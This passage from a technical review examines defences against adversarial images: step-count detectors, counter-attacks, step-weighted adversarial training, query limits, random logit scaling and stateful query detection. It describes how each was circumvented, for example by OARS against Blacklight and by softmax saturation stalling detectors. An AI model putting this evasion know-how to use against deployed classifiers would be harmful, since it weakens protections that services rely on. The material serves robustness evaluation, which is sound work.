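Adversarial training helps here because a large logit lead then requires a larger perturbation, so few examples can be both within the limit and far past the boundary. But an attacker can choose κ separately for each image, and the images that evade the detector at κ = 8 may not be the ones that evade it at κ = 10. An attacker who tries several values could therefore have a success rate higher than 3%.

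### Rejecting high counts as well

In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) had earlier done the opposite, treating a high step count as suspicious. They argue that in high-dimensional spaces almost every natural image is close to some decision boundary, although random noise rarely pushes it across. An image that a counter-attack needs many steps to push across a boundary is therefore unusual.

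The detector uses two kinds of test. The first adds Gaussian noise to the input and measures the total change in the predicted probabilities. A large change suggests that the input has barely crossed a decision boundary. The second counts the steps that a PGD attack needs to change the label, once toward a randomly chosen class and once toward any other class. A high count suggests that the attacker has pushed the input deep into the wrong class, perhaps to make it resist noise. The detector rejects an input that fails any of these tests.

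Combining the criteria is meant to leave the attacker no safe distance from the decision boundary, and experiments on ImageNet showed a conflict between them. With thresholds that allowed 20% false positives, the noise test caught 58.5% of adversarial images from a cross-entropy attack with a small learning rate, and the targeted count caught 20.5%. When the learning rate was ten times as large, the noise test caught 6.6% and the targeted count caught 72.4%. At the same false positive rate, the combined detector caught at least 49% of adversarial images under every attack in the main experiment. With 10% false positives, its worst result was 26.4%. On CIFAR-10, its worst results were 37.4% with 20% false positives and 18.7% with 10%.

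The untargeted count caught none of the attacked images on CIFAR-10. Yu, Hu and colleagues attribute this to saturation. The network was so certain about clean images that an untargeted attack took too many steps to change their labels, and a threshold high enough to let clean images through also let the adversarial ones through. For the same reason, on ImageNet they had to use a step size 40 times as large for the untargeted count as for the targeted one, and allow 1,000 steps instead of 200. The targeted count did not need this adjustment, because saturation does not weaken a targeted attack before it succeeds.

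### How Tramèr and colleagues defeated the two criteria

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented thirteen published defences, including this one. They noticed that in the original evaluation, at a budget of 0.1, PGD had succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and more than 32% with a margin loss. This was odd because success rates with the two losses usually differ by a few percentage points at most.

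The difference came from the code, which took steps proportional to the raw gradient instead of using the gradient's sign. The cross-entropy gradient often has a length of $10^{-5}$ or less on a confident input, but it can be as large as 1 on an uncertain one. The length of the margin loss gradient usually varies by no more than a factor of ten.

The detector used the same code to count steps, so its count depended on the classifier's confidence as well as the image's distance from the decision boundary. With a step size of 0.2 and a gradient of length $10^{-5}$, 1,000 steps would move an image by at most 0.002, while the counter-attack could change each pixel by up to 0.03. The counter-attack could therefore reach the step limit on a clean image without crossing a boundary that was well within range. Tramèr and colleagues think the defence would probably have worked better with sign steps.

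Their attack targeted the assumption behind both criteria, that no adversarial input can resist noise and also lie close to a boundary. They first used PGD with sign steps to create an example that the network misclassified with high confidence. They then searched along the line between this example and the original image for a point that passed both tests, and often found one. They did not need a loss function for the detector, whereas the original evaluation had combined four loss terms that were hard to optimise together. Pintor and colleagues' corrected attack, described in the previous section, later reduced this defence's robust accuracy to 1%.

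Attack as defense is easier to evade because it has no noise test and no upper limit on the step count. A high-confidence example like the one Tramèr and colleagues started from might pass without any further search, if it stays within the budget.

### How saturation can hide an adversarial input

For attack as defense, saturation creates a second way to raise the step count. The argument below is derived from the arithmetic in earlier sections and is not an experimental result for this detector.

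Suppose the attacker pushes an image so far into wrong class $t$ that every other logit trails by more than the underflow threshold, which is 87 to 104 in float32. The counter-attack tries to raise the cross-entropy loss for $t$, which the network now predicts. The gradient is exactly zero, so the basic iterative method leaves the image and its label unchanged, and the counter-attack runs to its step limit. Zhao and colleagues suggest saving time by treating any input that reaches the limit as benign. Even without that rule, the step count would be at its maximum, so the Z-score detector would accept the input.

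The combined detector has the same weakness. Two of its four counter-attacks are versions of the basic iterative method, and both would stall on the same input. Since two benign votes are enough, the input would pass regardless of the other two votes. The boundary attack uses only predicted labels, so saturation doesn't affect it, but it was the least accurate detector in most of the tests.

How much the attacker must change the input depends on the scale of the logits. In the MNIST results above, each unit of κ added about 0.1 to the $\ell_2$ change. If that rate continued, a lead of 104 would require a total change of about 12, well beyond the limit of 8.4. If the same network had logits 80 times as large, roughly the effect that Carlini and Wagner measured for defensive distillation, a lead of 104 would correspond to only 1.3 on the original scale. The attacker could reach it with a change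 about 8% larger than the minimum.

The detector would also look better in an ordinary evaluation if the network had such large logits. Most clean images would reach the step limit, while adversarial examples just across the boundary would have small margins, usable gradients and low counts. The counts would separate the two groups almost perfectly, even if some clean images were close to a boundary. A high detection score on a saturated network may therefore mean only that the detector separates large margins from small ones.

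Less extreme saturation can also raise the step count. If rounding removes only the predicted class's term from the gradient, the counter-attack may move in a poor direction and take extra steps, which makes the input look more robust than it is.

The running times that Yu, Hu and colleagues report give some indirect support. On CIFAR-10, their untargeted counter-attack took an average of 5.2 seconds on clean images, 0.06 seconds on adversarial images made with cross-entropy, and 9.6 seconds on those made with a margin loss. A detector that rejected quick label changes would have caught most of the cross-entropy images but passed much of the margin-loss group. Yu, Hu and colleagues attribute the long times to distance, because the margin loss had pushed those images much further past the boundary. Running times alone cannot separate this explanation from saturation. On ImageNet, the margin-loss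 images took only 0.24 seconds, against 4.5 seconds for clean ones, so the slowdown is not universal.

Running the counter-attack on the margin loss removes the numerical part of the problem, because the step count then depends on the distance to the boundary, the step size and the quality of the direction, but not on the softmax. The defender would have to measure the benign counts again, since saturated clean images would also need fewer steps. An example that really is far past the boundary still takes many steps, so an attacker can still raise the count with κ, but only by using a larger perturbation.

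A defender who keeps cross-entropy could also avoid the stall by targeting the counter-attack at the runner-up class. In either case, the defender should treat an input that never moved as undecided rather than as having passed the test.

### A theorem for Carlini-Wagner counter-attacks

Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*, prove that one kind of counter-attack can separate attacked images from clean ones perfectly in the limit. Softmax saturation does not affect their detector, because it measures how far the counter-attack moves the image, not how many steps it takes, and its loss uses logits.

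The theorem covers Carlini and Wagner's attack with an $\ell_2$ distance and κ = 0. Starting from an image $x_0$ that the network assigns to class $y$, the attack minimises

$$F(x) = \|x - x_0\|_2^2 + a \max\Big(z_y(x) - \max_{i \neq y} z_i(x),\ 0\Big),$$

where $a$ is a large constant. The proof has three parts.

Once the image has crossed into another class, the second term is zero and the remaining distance term pulls the image back toward $x_0$. The attack therefore cannot converge to a point inside the wrong class, so if it succeeds, it converges to a point $x^*$ on the decision boundary. Convergence requires step sizes that shrink toward zero slowly enough for their sum to be infinite.

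The second part limits how far the counter-attack can go. Suppose the first attack stopped at a point $x_k$ within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x^*$ (here $\varepsilon$ is not the perturbation budget). Rottmann and colleagues show that whenever the counter-attack is between $2\varepsilon$ and $3\varepsilon$ from $x^*$, its next step brings it closer. Its steps are too short to cross this ring in one move, so it never gets more than $3\varepsilon$ from $x^*$. By the triangle inequality, it never moves more than $4\varepsilon$ from its starting point.

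The third part compares attacked and clean images. As the first attack runs longer, $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, and so does the distance that the counter-attack covers. A randomly chosen clean image lies exactly on a boundary with probability zero, so its distance stays positive. The AUROC therefore tends to 1 as the number of iterations grows, which means that an attack is easier to detect the more it minimises the change to the image.

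The result requires a piecewise linear network, such as a ReLU network, and the ball of radius $3\varepsilon$ around $x^*$ must contain only linear regions that touch $x^*$. The loss must have a nonzero gradient in each region where the counter-attack is still running, and the edges of the regions must not coincide with the decision boundary. The counter-attack also needs a large enough penalty constant, small enough steps, and a rule that stops it when the label changes. Rottmann and colleagues could check the geometric conditions on a two-dimensional example, where the separation was perfect, but not on image classifiers.

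They then ran both attacks for 1,000 iterations with default settings. When both minimised the $\ell_2$ distance, as in the theorem, the AUROC was 99.13% on CIFAR-10 and 96.04% on ImageNet. At one threshold on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 4,803 of 5,000 attacked images and wrongly rejected 191 of 5,000 clean ones. The paper's highest score, 99.73%, comes from a case the theorem does not cover, in which the first attack minimised the largest change to any pixel value on ImageNet images and the counter-attack minimised the number of values it changed.

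The theorem does not extend to κ > 0, where the first attack settles at some positive distance from the boundary however long it runs. Rottmann and colleagues leave this case to future work, though they expect the detector would still detect the attack. The κ results from Zhao and colleagues suggest that this expectation holds for small κ but is less likely to hold as κ grows.

### Rejecting unusually large logits

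An attacker who raises κ also raises the logits, and the defender can check for unusually large logits without running an attack. The defender records the largest logit for each image in a clean set, then rejects any input whose largest logit exceeds the maximum, or a high percentile, of those values. A threshold at the highest logit in the ImageNet validation set would have rejected all three images that Ozbulak and colleagues optimised far past the boundary, even though their confidence of 1 was not unusual.

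This check complements a step counter because it catches deep examples and misses shallow ones. A similar limit on the logit margin could also prevent the stalling described above. If the defender rejected every input with a margin above 80, no accepted input could reach the float32 underflow threshold at the softmax. But the limit would be least useful on heavily saturated networks, where stalling is most likely, because many clean images also exceed that margin and would be rejected.

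An attacker can also avoid it easily by setting κ to the median margin of clean images and stopping there, which produces an example with normal logits. The example's step count may or may not be normal, depending on how steeply the logits change around it. In a narrow region of the wrong class, an example with a normal margin may be only a short distance from the boundary.

In *The Odds Are Odd* (2019), Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann proposed a subtler test that adds random noise to an input and examines how the class scores change. Rottmann and colleagues list its accuracy as 91.6% against Carlini-Wagner examples on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented this test too, with an attack that makes the input's representation at an inner layer match that of a natural image from another class. Such an input should have logits like those of a natural image, and might also have a similar step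 count.

### Recovering the original label

Rejecting an adversarial input is sometimes not enough. A car that detects an altered road sign still has to determine whether it is a stop sign. Morimoto and colleagues therefore use the counter-attack to recover the original label. They attack a flagged input until the predicted class changes, then take the new class as the original one. The method needs no training and no limit on the step count, because they assume that every flagged input is adversarial.

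With two classes, the first label change always gives an adversarial input its correct label, but with more classes the counter-attack has to enter the correct neighbouring region. Morimoto and colleagues tested seven untargeted attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and recovered the original label for at least 91% of the examples in every case. Their three simple counter-attacks gave similar results. On CIFAR-10, examples from the basic iterative method differed from the original images by an average $\ell_2$ distance of 0.27, and the same method, used as the counter-attack, restored their labels with a change of about 0.0008.

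After a targeted attack, the nearest class other than the target may not be the image's original class. The table shows how often the basic iterative method recovered the original CIFAR-10 label, by the rank the network gave the target class on the original image.

| First attack | Target ranked 2nd | Target ranked 3rd | Target ranked 5th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.7% | 27.1% | 12.2% |
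| Basic iterative method | 99.8% | 93.7% | 84.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 99.8% | 93.7% | 84.8% |

When the target ranks low, a third class may lie between it and the original, and the counter-attack stops at that third class. The fast gradient sign method makes this worse because it moves the image a long way in a straight line. A similar failure should occur when Ozbulak and colleagues' method has pushed an example toward two wrong classes at once, since the smallest change that alters the label would switch it from one wrong class to the other.

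The method also depends on the detector. Morimoto and colleagues combined it with attack as defense, using the basic iterative method for both detection and recovery. On CIFAR-10, the system correctly labeled 88.8% of adversarial inputs, averaged over four attacks, and 86.6% of benign ones. The detector accepted the same share of benign inputs. Whenever the detector wrongly flags a benign image, the recovery step attacks it until its correct label changes to a wrong one.

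Morimoto and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the recovery step. Such an attacker could use the derivation above to try to saturate the network in the wrong class. Two of the three counter-attacks, the fast gradient sign method and the basic iterative method, follow the gradient of a loss, so they would never change the label if that loss is cross-entropy and its gradient is zero. The third, DeepFool, would still work if it used logits, though it might not reach the original class from so far away.

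## Step counts in training and as limits on an attacker

Step counts have uses besides detection. Some forms of adversarial training use them to choose which images, or which attacked versions of an image, the network learns from, so a misleading count can produce a network that is weaker than its test results suggest. Some robustness claims also include a limit on how many steps or queries an attacker may make, which matters only if someone can enforce it.

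### Weighting training images by step count

Ordinary adversarial training weights every attacked image equally in the loss. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that this wastes the network's capacity. Late in training, the network already classifies most attacked images correctly, and these outweigh the few that could still improve the decision boundary. This can cause robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on test images.

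The proposed method, GAIRAT, gives more weight to images near the boundary. It estimates how near an image is by the fewest PGD steps that make the network misclassify it. If that step count is $n$ and the attack runs for $N$ steps, the weight is

$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1 - 2n/N)\big)}{2}.$$

The constant $\lambda$ shifts the curve, and a very large $\lambda$ gives every image a weight of 1, as in ordinary adversarial training. The program then divides each weight by the total for the batch. For a batch of four images, with $N = 10$ and $\lambda = -1$, the formula gives:

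| Step count | Weight | Share of the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (misclassified without an attack) | 0.9997 | 40.3% |
| 2 | 0.982 | 39.6% |
| 4 | 0.500 | 20.1% |
| 10 | 0.000006 | 0.0002% |

Equal weights would give each image a share of 25%. The last image has almost no influence on training, which makes sense only if a count of 10 means the boundary is far away.

The method treats the step count times the step size as an estimate of distance, which is doubtful at the usual settings. With a step size of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, an attack that starts from the clean image can reach the edge of the budget in four steps. A count above four therefore reflects how long PGD searched inside the budget, not the distance to the boundary. The published algorithm also checks the label before each of the ten steps but not after the last one, so an image that the network first misclassifies after step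 10 gets the same count as one it never misclassifies. An image with a zero gradient would also get that count, although adversarially trained networks rarely saturate so heavily.

In the first results on CIFAR-10, a wide ResNet trained with GAIRAT had a robust accuracy of 57.81% under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 51.96% for ordinary adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was only about one point lower. Under a stronger version of PGD, with five random starts of 40 steps each, the figures were 55.61% and 51.28%. But an appendix reports that a Carlini-Wagner attack reduced the accuracy of smaller networks trained with either method to around 40%. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the attacks used in training and testing, and leaves the problem for future work.

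### Multiplying the logits by 10

*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Masi and colleagues, 2021) reports that a small change to PGD lowered GAIRAT's robust accuracy by about ten points. The change was to multiply the network's logits by a constant before computing the cross-entropy loss. Hitaj and colleagues tried constants from 0.01 to 100, and GAIRAT's robust accuracy was lowest at 10. The table also includes friendly adversarial training, described below. The figures for unscaled logits come from the GAIRAT paper.

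| Training method | PGD, 20 steps | Same, logits × 10 | PGD, 5 starts of 40 steps | Same, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% | 49.96% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79% | 68.63% | 45.80% | 69.30% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 50.32% | 43.27% |

GAIRAT is less robust than ordinary adversarial training when we compare each network's lowest result. Multiplying the logits weakened the attack on the other two networks, so a tester has to try several constants, including 1, which leaves the logits unchanged.

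Hitaj and colleagues say that multiplying the logits restores the gradient, and they cite Croce and Hein's experiment on a saturated network. But Croce and Hein divided the logits, and PGD's steps don't depend on the gradient's length.

A change in the attack's direction is a more likely explanation. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 1.0 and three wrong classes have 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5. Cross-entropy then gives the runner-up 40% of the weight on wrong classes, and the attack pushes toward all three. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the runner-up's share to 91%, so the attack concentrates on it. This would matter most on a network with low confidence, and GAIRAT may well produce one, because its training does little to enlarge the margins of images with high counts. Hitaj and colleagues did not publish logit margins, so this explanation is untested.

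More steps would not have exposed the weakness. Hitaj and colleagues mention a test with 200 very small PGD steps that hardly lowered GAIRAT's accuracy. They did not run AutoAttack on the network they retrained.

### A stalled attack, and margins instead of counts

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) give an example of a misleading count in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*. They ran PGD on one image for up to 50 steps. The loss stopped rising at about step 14 and the label never changed, so the image got the maximum count of 50, and GAIRAT would have treated it as one of the safest. When they added momentum and chose the size of each step by a line search, the attack changed the label at step 15.

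They replace the count with a probabilistic margin, the probability of the correct class minus that of the strongest wrong class:

$$\mathrm{PM} = p_y - \max_{i \neq y} p_i.$$

It runs from 1, when the network is certain of the correct class, to −1, when it is certain of a wrong one. The preferred version measures it on the attacked image. The weight, before normalisation, is

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\gamma(\mathrm{PM} - \beta)}}.$$

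With $\gamma = 10$ and $\beta = -0.5$, the values for ordinary adversarial training, an image exactly on the boundary has a weight of 0.007. Most of the weight goes to images that the attack has pushed well into a wrong class.

A probabilistic margin can take any value in its range, whereas a step count from ten-step PGD can take only eleven values. The margin also doesn't depend on how many steps the attack took to reach its end point. But it does depend on where the attack ended, so a stalled attack can still make a vulnerable image look safe. The margin also changes with the scale of the logits, even though the decision boundary doesn't.

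Wang and colleagues compared their method, MAIL, with the other methods on CIFAR-10, using a wide ResNet and a budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training method | Clean images | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 87.80 | 49.43 | 53.38 | 48.46 |
| GAIRAT | 86.30 | 58.74 | 45.57 | 40.30 |
| MAIL with ordinary adversarial training | 84.83 | 58.86 | 51.26 | 47.10 |
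| TRADES | 86.36 | 54.88 | 56.18 | 53.40 |
| MAIL with TRADES | 84.00 | 57.40 | 56.20 | 53.90 |

GAIRAT is nine points better than ordinary adversarial training under PGD and eight points worse under AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor AutoAttack result to unreliable step counts, and replacing the counts with margins, as MAIL does, recovers most of the loss. But MAIL with ordinary adversarial training still scores nearly 12 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, while the unweighted network scores only one point lower. Uneven weights therefore seem to make networks more resistant to cross-entropy attacks than to others, however the developer chooses the weights. Under AutoAttack, MAIL improves TRADES by half a point and makes ordinary adversarial training slightly worse.

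### Stopping the training attack early

Friendly adversarial training changes the attacked images used in training. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) that a full PGD attack can push an image so far that it lands among ordinary images of another class. The network then has to give nearly identical inputs different labels, which lowers its accuracy on clean images.

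Zhang and colleagues' method stops PGD soon after the predicted label changes. A setting $\tau$ fixes how many more steps the attack takes after that. At $\tau = 0$ it stops at once, and if $\tau$ equals the maximum number of steps, the method is ordinary adversarial training. If the label never changes, PGD runs to the limit. In their experiments, raising $\tau$ above 2 kept lowering clean accuracy without improving robustness. Stopping early also saves computation, especially at the start of training, when the network is easy to fool.

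In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a wide ResNet reached 89.34% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with a published 87.30% for ordinary adversarial training. Its accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was about the same (46.13% against 45.80%). They concluded that robustness need not reduce accuracy on clean images.

Later tests showed that friendly training slightly reduces robustness and improves accuracy on clean inputs. The GAIRAT paper points out that the original comparison used only the final version of each network, after robust overfitting had set in. At the best point in training, robust accuracy under PGD with five starts was 51.28% for ordinary adversarial training and 46.14% for friendly training. In Wang and colleagues' tests, which used a different training schedule, friendly training gained 1.9 points of clean accuracy and lost 1.0 point under AutoAttack. Unlike GAIRAT's results, those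 of friendly training did not depend on a weak test.

### Steps offline and queries online

A claim that a network is "robust to 20 steps of PGD" describes how many steps the evaluator ran. An attacker who has the model can run 20,000 steps on private hardware and submit only the finished image, so the defender cannot see or limit the steps.

An attacker without a copy of the model has to query it, and the owner can count queries, charge for them or refuse to answer. A query limit can hinder the attacker, but it needs to be low. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier with Square Attack, which uses the returned scores. The attack fooled the classifier on every image, after an average of 115 queries. On an ImageNet classifier, the average was 74.

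A single step can also take many queries. NES, an attack that estimates the gradient from random samples, used 30 queries per step on CIFAR-10 in the same study. A limit of 1,000 queries would allow it about 33 steps, compared with nearly 1,000 for an attack that makes one query per step.

Query limits do little against transfer attacks because the attacker runs every step on a substitute network and may need only one query to the real one. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) notes that building the substitute requires training data similar to the original and can be expensive for large models. That cost doesn't depend on the query limit.

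### What rounded confidences hide

A score-based attack relies on measuring how the scores change when the image changes slightly. If the service rounds its probabilities, those changes may disappear.

With two decimal places, every confidence above 0.995 appears as 1.00, which happens once the combined margin $m$ exceeds 5.3. With four decimal places, the threshold is 9.9, so an attacker could reduce the margin from 20 to 10 and see no change. On a saturated classifier, floating-point arithmetic hides changes in the same way, even if the confidences aren't deliberately rounded.

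A service that rounds the top confidence still reveals the logit margin if it returns the small probabilities in full. The difference between the logarithms of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so a runner-up probability of $2 \times 10^{-9}$ gives a margin of about 20. To hide the margin, the service has to round every probability to a fixed number of decimal places or return only the label.

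An attacker who sees only the predicted label can still attack the classifier. HopSkipJump starts from any image that the classifier assigns to a wrong class and searches for the boundary along the line back to the original image. Each query halves the remaining interval, so 20 queries locate the boundary to within a millionth of the starting distance. The attack then tries small random changes around that point. The labels show which changes cross the boundary, and averaging them gives an approximate direction away from it. The attack takes a step in that direction, searches back toward the original image and repeats.

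None of this uses confidence, so neither rounding nor saturation affects it. However, Lee and colleagues put the number of queries an attacker needs at up to tens of thousands, all for very similar images, although some newer attacks need far fewer.

### Random logit scaling

Random logit scaling falsifies the scores instead of rounding them. For each query, the service multiplies all the logits by a new random number, drawn uniformly from a range such as 0.5 to 10 or 0.5 to 1,000. The predicted label stays the same, so accuracy does not fall. But the same image gets a different confidence each time, so the attacker can't tell whether a score changed because of the image or the random number. If a small multiplier makes the correct class's lead look unusually small, a search attack may keep a useless change and then reject better ones.

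In the wider range, about 99% of multipliers exceed 10. Such a multiplier raises an ordinary margin of 2 to more than 20, which is enough to round the confidence to 1 in float32, so the defence is close to deliberate saturation.

Dashtbani and colleagues tested the defence against five attacks, with a budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries per image. The table gives the attacks' success rates without the defence and with multipliers from 0.5 to 1,000.

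| Attack | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, defended | ImageNet, no defence | ImageNet, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.5% | 73.0% | 99.3% | 56.9% |
| Bandit | 100% | 1.6% | 99.6% | 27.5% |
| Square | 100% | 43.1% | 100% | 48.5% |
| SignHunter | 100% | 17.9% | 100% | 21.4% |
| ZO-signSGD | 94.6% | 65.4% | 79.2% | 48.5% |

The protection is much weaker at a larger budget of 0.1, where Square Attack succeeded on 85% of the CIFAR-10 images and 87% of the ImageNet images. The defence also raised the expected calibration error on CIFAR-10 from 2.7% to 4.5%.

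Doubling the limit from 5,000 to 10,000 queries raised Square Attack's success rate by only about two points, because false scores keep the attack from making progress. Dashtbani and colleagues, who note the small gain, take it as a sign of genuine robustness. But the scaling doesn't move the decision boundary, so every adversarial example that Square Attack found on the undefended network still exists.

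The adaptive attack on the defence sends each image several times and averages the scores. Averaging 10 queries at each step raised Square Attack's success rate only to between 43% and 55%, depending on the range of multipliers. Averaging 100 raised it to between 72% and 74%, with successful attacks taking about 2,100 queries on average. The defence increases the number of queries needed roughly 20-fold on most images, but does not prevent the attack.

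The difference-of-logits ratio removes a multiplier more efficiently than averaging does, in a single query, because it doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. In the study's threat model, the service returns the scaled logits, so an attacker could compute this ratio directly. If the service returned probabilities, their logarithms would give the same ratio unless rounding or underflow had removed the small probabilities. Dashtbani and colleagues did not try such a loss, so their success rates may greatly understate what an informed attacker could achieve.

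The same study shows that such results can change substantially when an attack is adapted to the defence. An earlier defence, AAA, reshapes the scores so that the loss rises and falls like a sine wave, which traps attacks in false minima. When Dashtbani and colleagues made Square Attack reverse direction after ten failed attempts, its success rate against AAA rose from 46% to 81%. They acknowledge that random logit scaling has little effect on attacks that use only labels.

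### Tracking similar queries

A service can also keep a history of queries and look for sequences that someone might be using to build an adversarial example, as Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. This approach can work against both score-based and label-based attacks, because both send many slightly different versions of one image.

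The first version compared each query with earlier ones from the same account and banned the account if they were too similar. An attacker could avoid this by opening more accounts. Blacklight, a later system, compares queries from all accounts. It converts groups of pixels into short codes called hashes and rejects an image if too many of its hashes match those of an earlier query. Its developers reported that no attack succeeded. They assumed the service would clear its history daily and estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years.

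*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes OARS, a method that uses a defence's rejections to help attacks evade it. OARS first sends test queries to find the smallest change that the service doesn't recognise as a repeat. It then makes its random samples and steps at least that large, and replaces any query that the service rejects. The table shows the results against Blacklight for 100 images per attack. QEBA is a variant of HopSkipJump that samples from a smaller set of directions, and SurFree searches for the boundary without estimating a gradient.

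| Attack | What it sees | Success without OARS, CIFAR-10 | Success with OARS, CIFAR-10 | Average queries | Success with OARS, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Probabilities | 0% | 99% | 1,540 | 100% |
| Square | Probabilities | 0% | 93% | 218 | 84% |
| HopSkipJump | Label | 0% | 82% | 1,615 | 50% |
| QEBA | Label | 0% | 98% | 1,294 | 50% |
| SurFree | Label | 0% | 81% | 145 | 93% |
| Boundary | Label | 0% | 98% | 3,302 | 38% |

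The averages cover only successful attacks on CIFAR-10. Feng and colleagues estimate that the extra queries would cost $1 to $18 at online services' prices. Blacklight had in effect set a minimum step size, and most attacks could work with larger steps. On ImageNet, Blacklight still stopped at least half of the attempts by three of the label-only attacks, and HopSkipJump's successful attacks there took 27,620 queries on average.

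The defender could lower the similarity threshold for rejecting a query, but would then reject more honest users. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive upper bounds on the detection rate for a general class of these systems and show that a higher detection rate comes with more false alarms. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) criticises comparing queries one pair at a time, because harmless queries can be unexpectedly similar and an attacker can tune each query to stay just below the threshold.

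Lee and colleagues therefore examine whole sequences. An attacker chooses each query in response to the classifier's last answer, which distinguishes an attack from harmless sequences of similar images, such as frames from a security camera. Their system first collects similar queries, using secret random hashes and a lower similarity threshold, and then tests whether the classifier's scores are correlated over time. It detected up to 100% of attack sequences with at most 6% false positives, compared with 97% and 42% for an earlier system. It also withstood OARS, but OARS was designed to defeat similarity checks, so this result is little evidence that the system would detect an attacker who also disguises the pattern in the scores. If one sequence in a thousand were an attack, a false positive rate of 6% would still mean about 60 false alarms for each real attack. A saturated classifier's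 probabilities may hardly change during an attack, so the defender should run the correlation test on logits instead.

### Questions to ask of a defence stated in steps

- **Whose attack produced the number?** A count from the defender's own code needs a repeat by someone who knows the defence and tries to break it. The repeat should include a transfer attack and, for a service, an attack that uses only labels.
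- **Which loss did the attack use?** The answer should also say whether the loss used logits or probabilities, and at what scale. If the attack saw only scores that the defence had changed, the evaluator should explain how it corrected for the change.
- **How large was each step?** The steps should be able to cross the whole budget with some to spare. For a black-box attack, the report should also give the number of queries per step.
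- **Who enforces the limit?** If the attacker can obtain the model, nobody does. If a service enforces it, the owner should say whether the limit applies to an account, to a group of similar images or to all users together, and what an attacker would pay to get around it.
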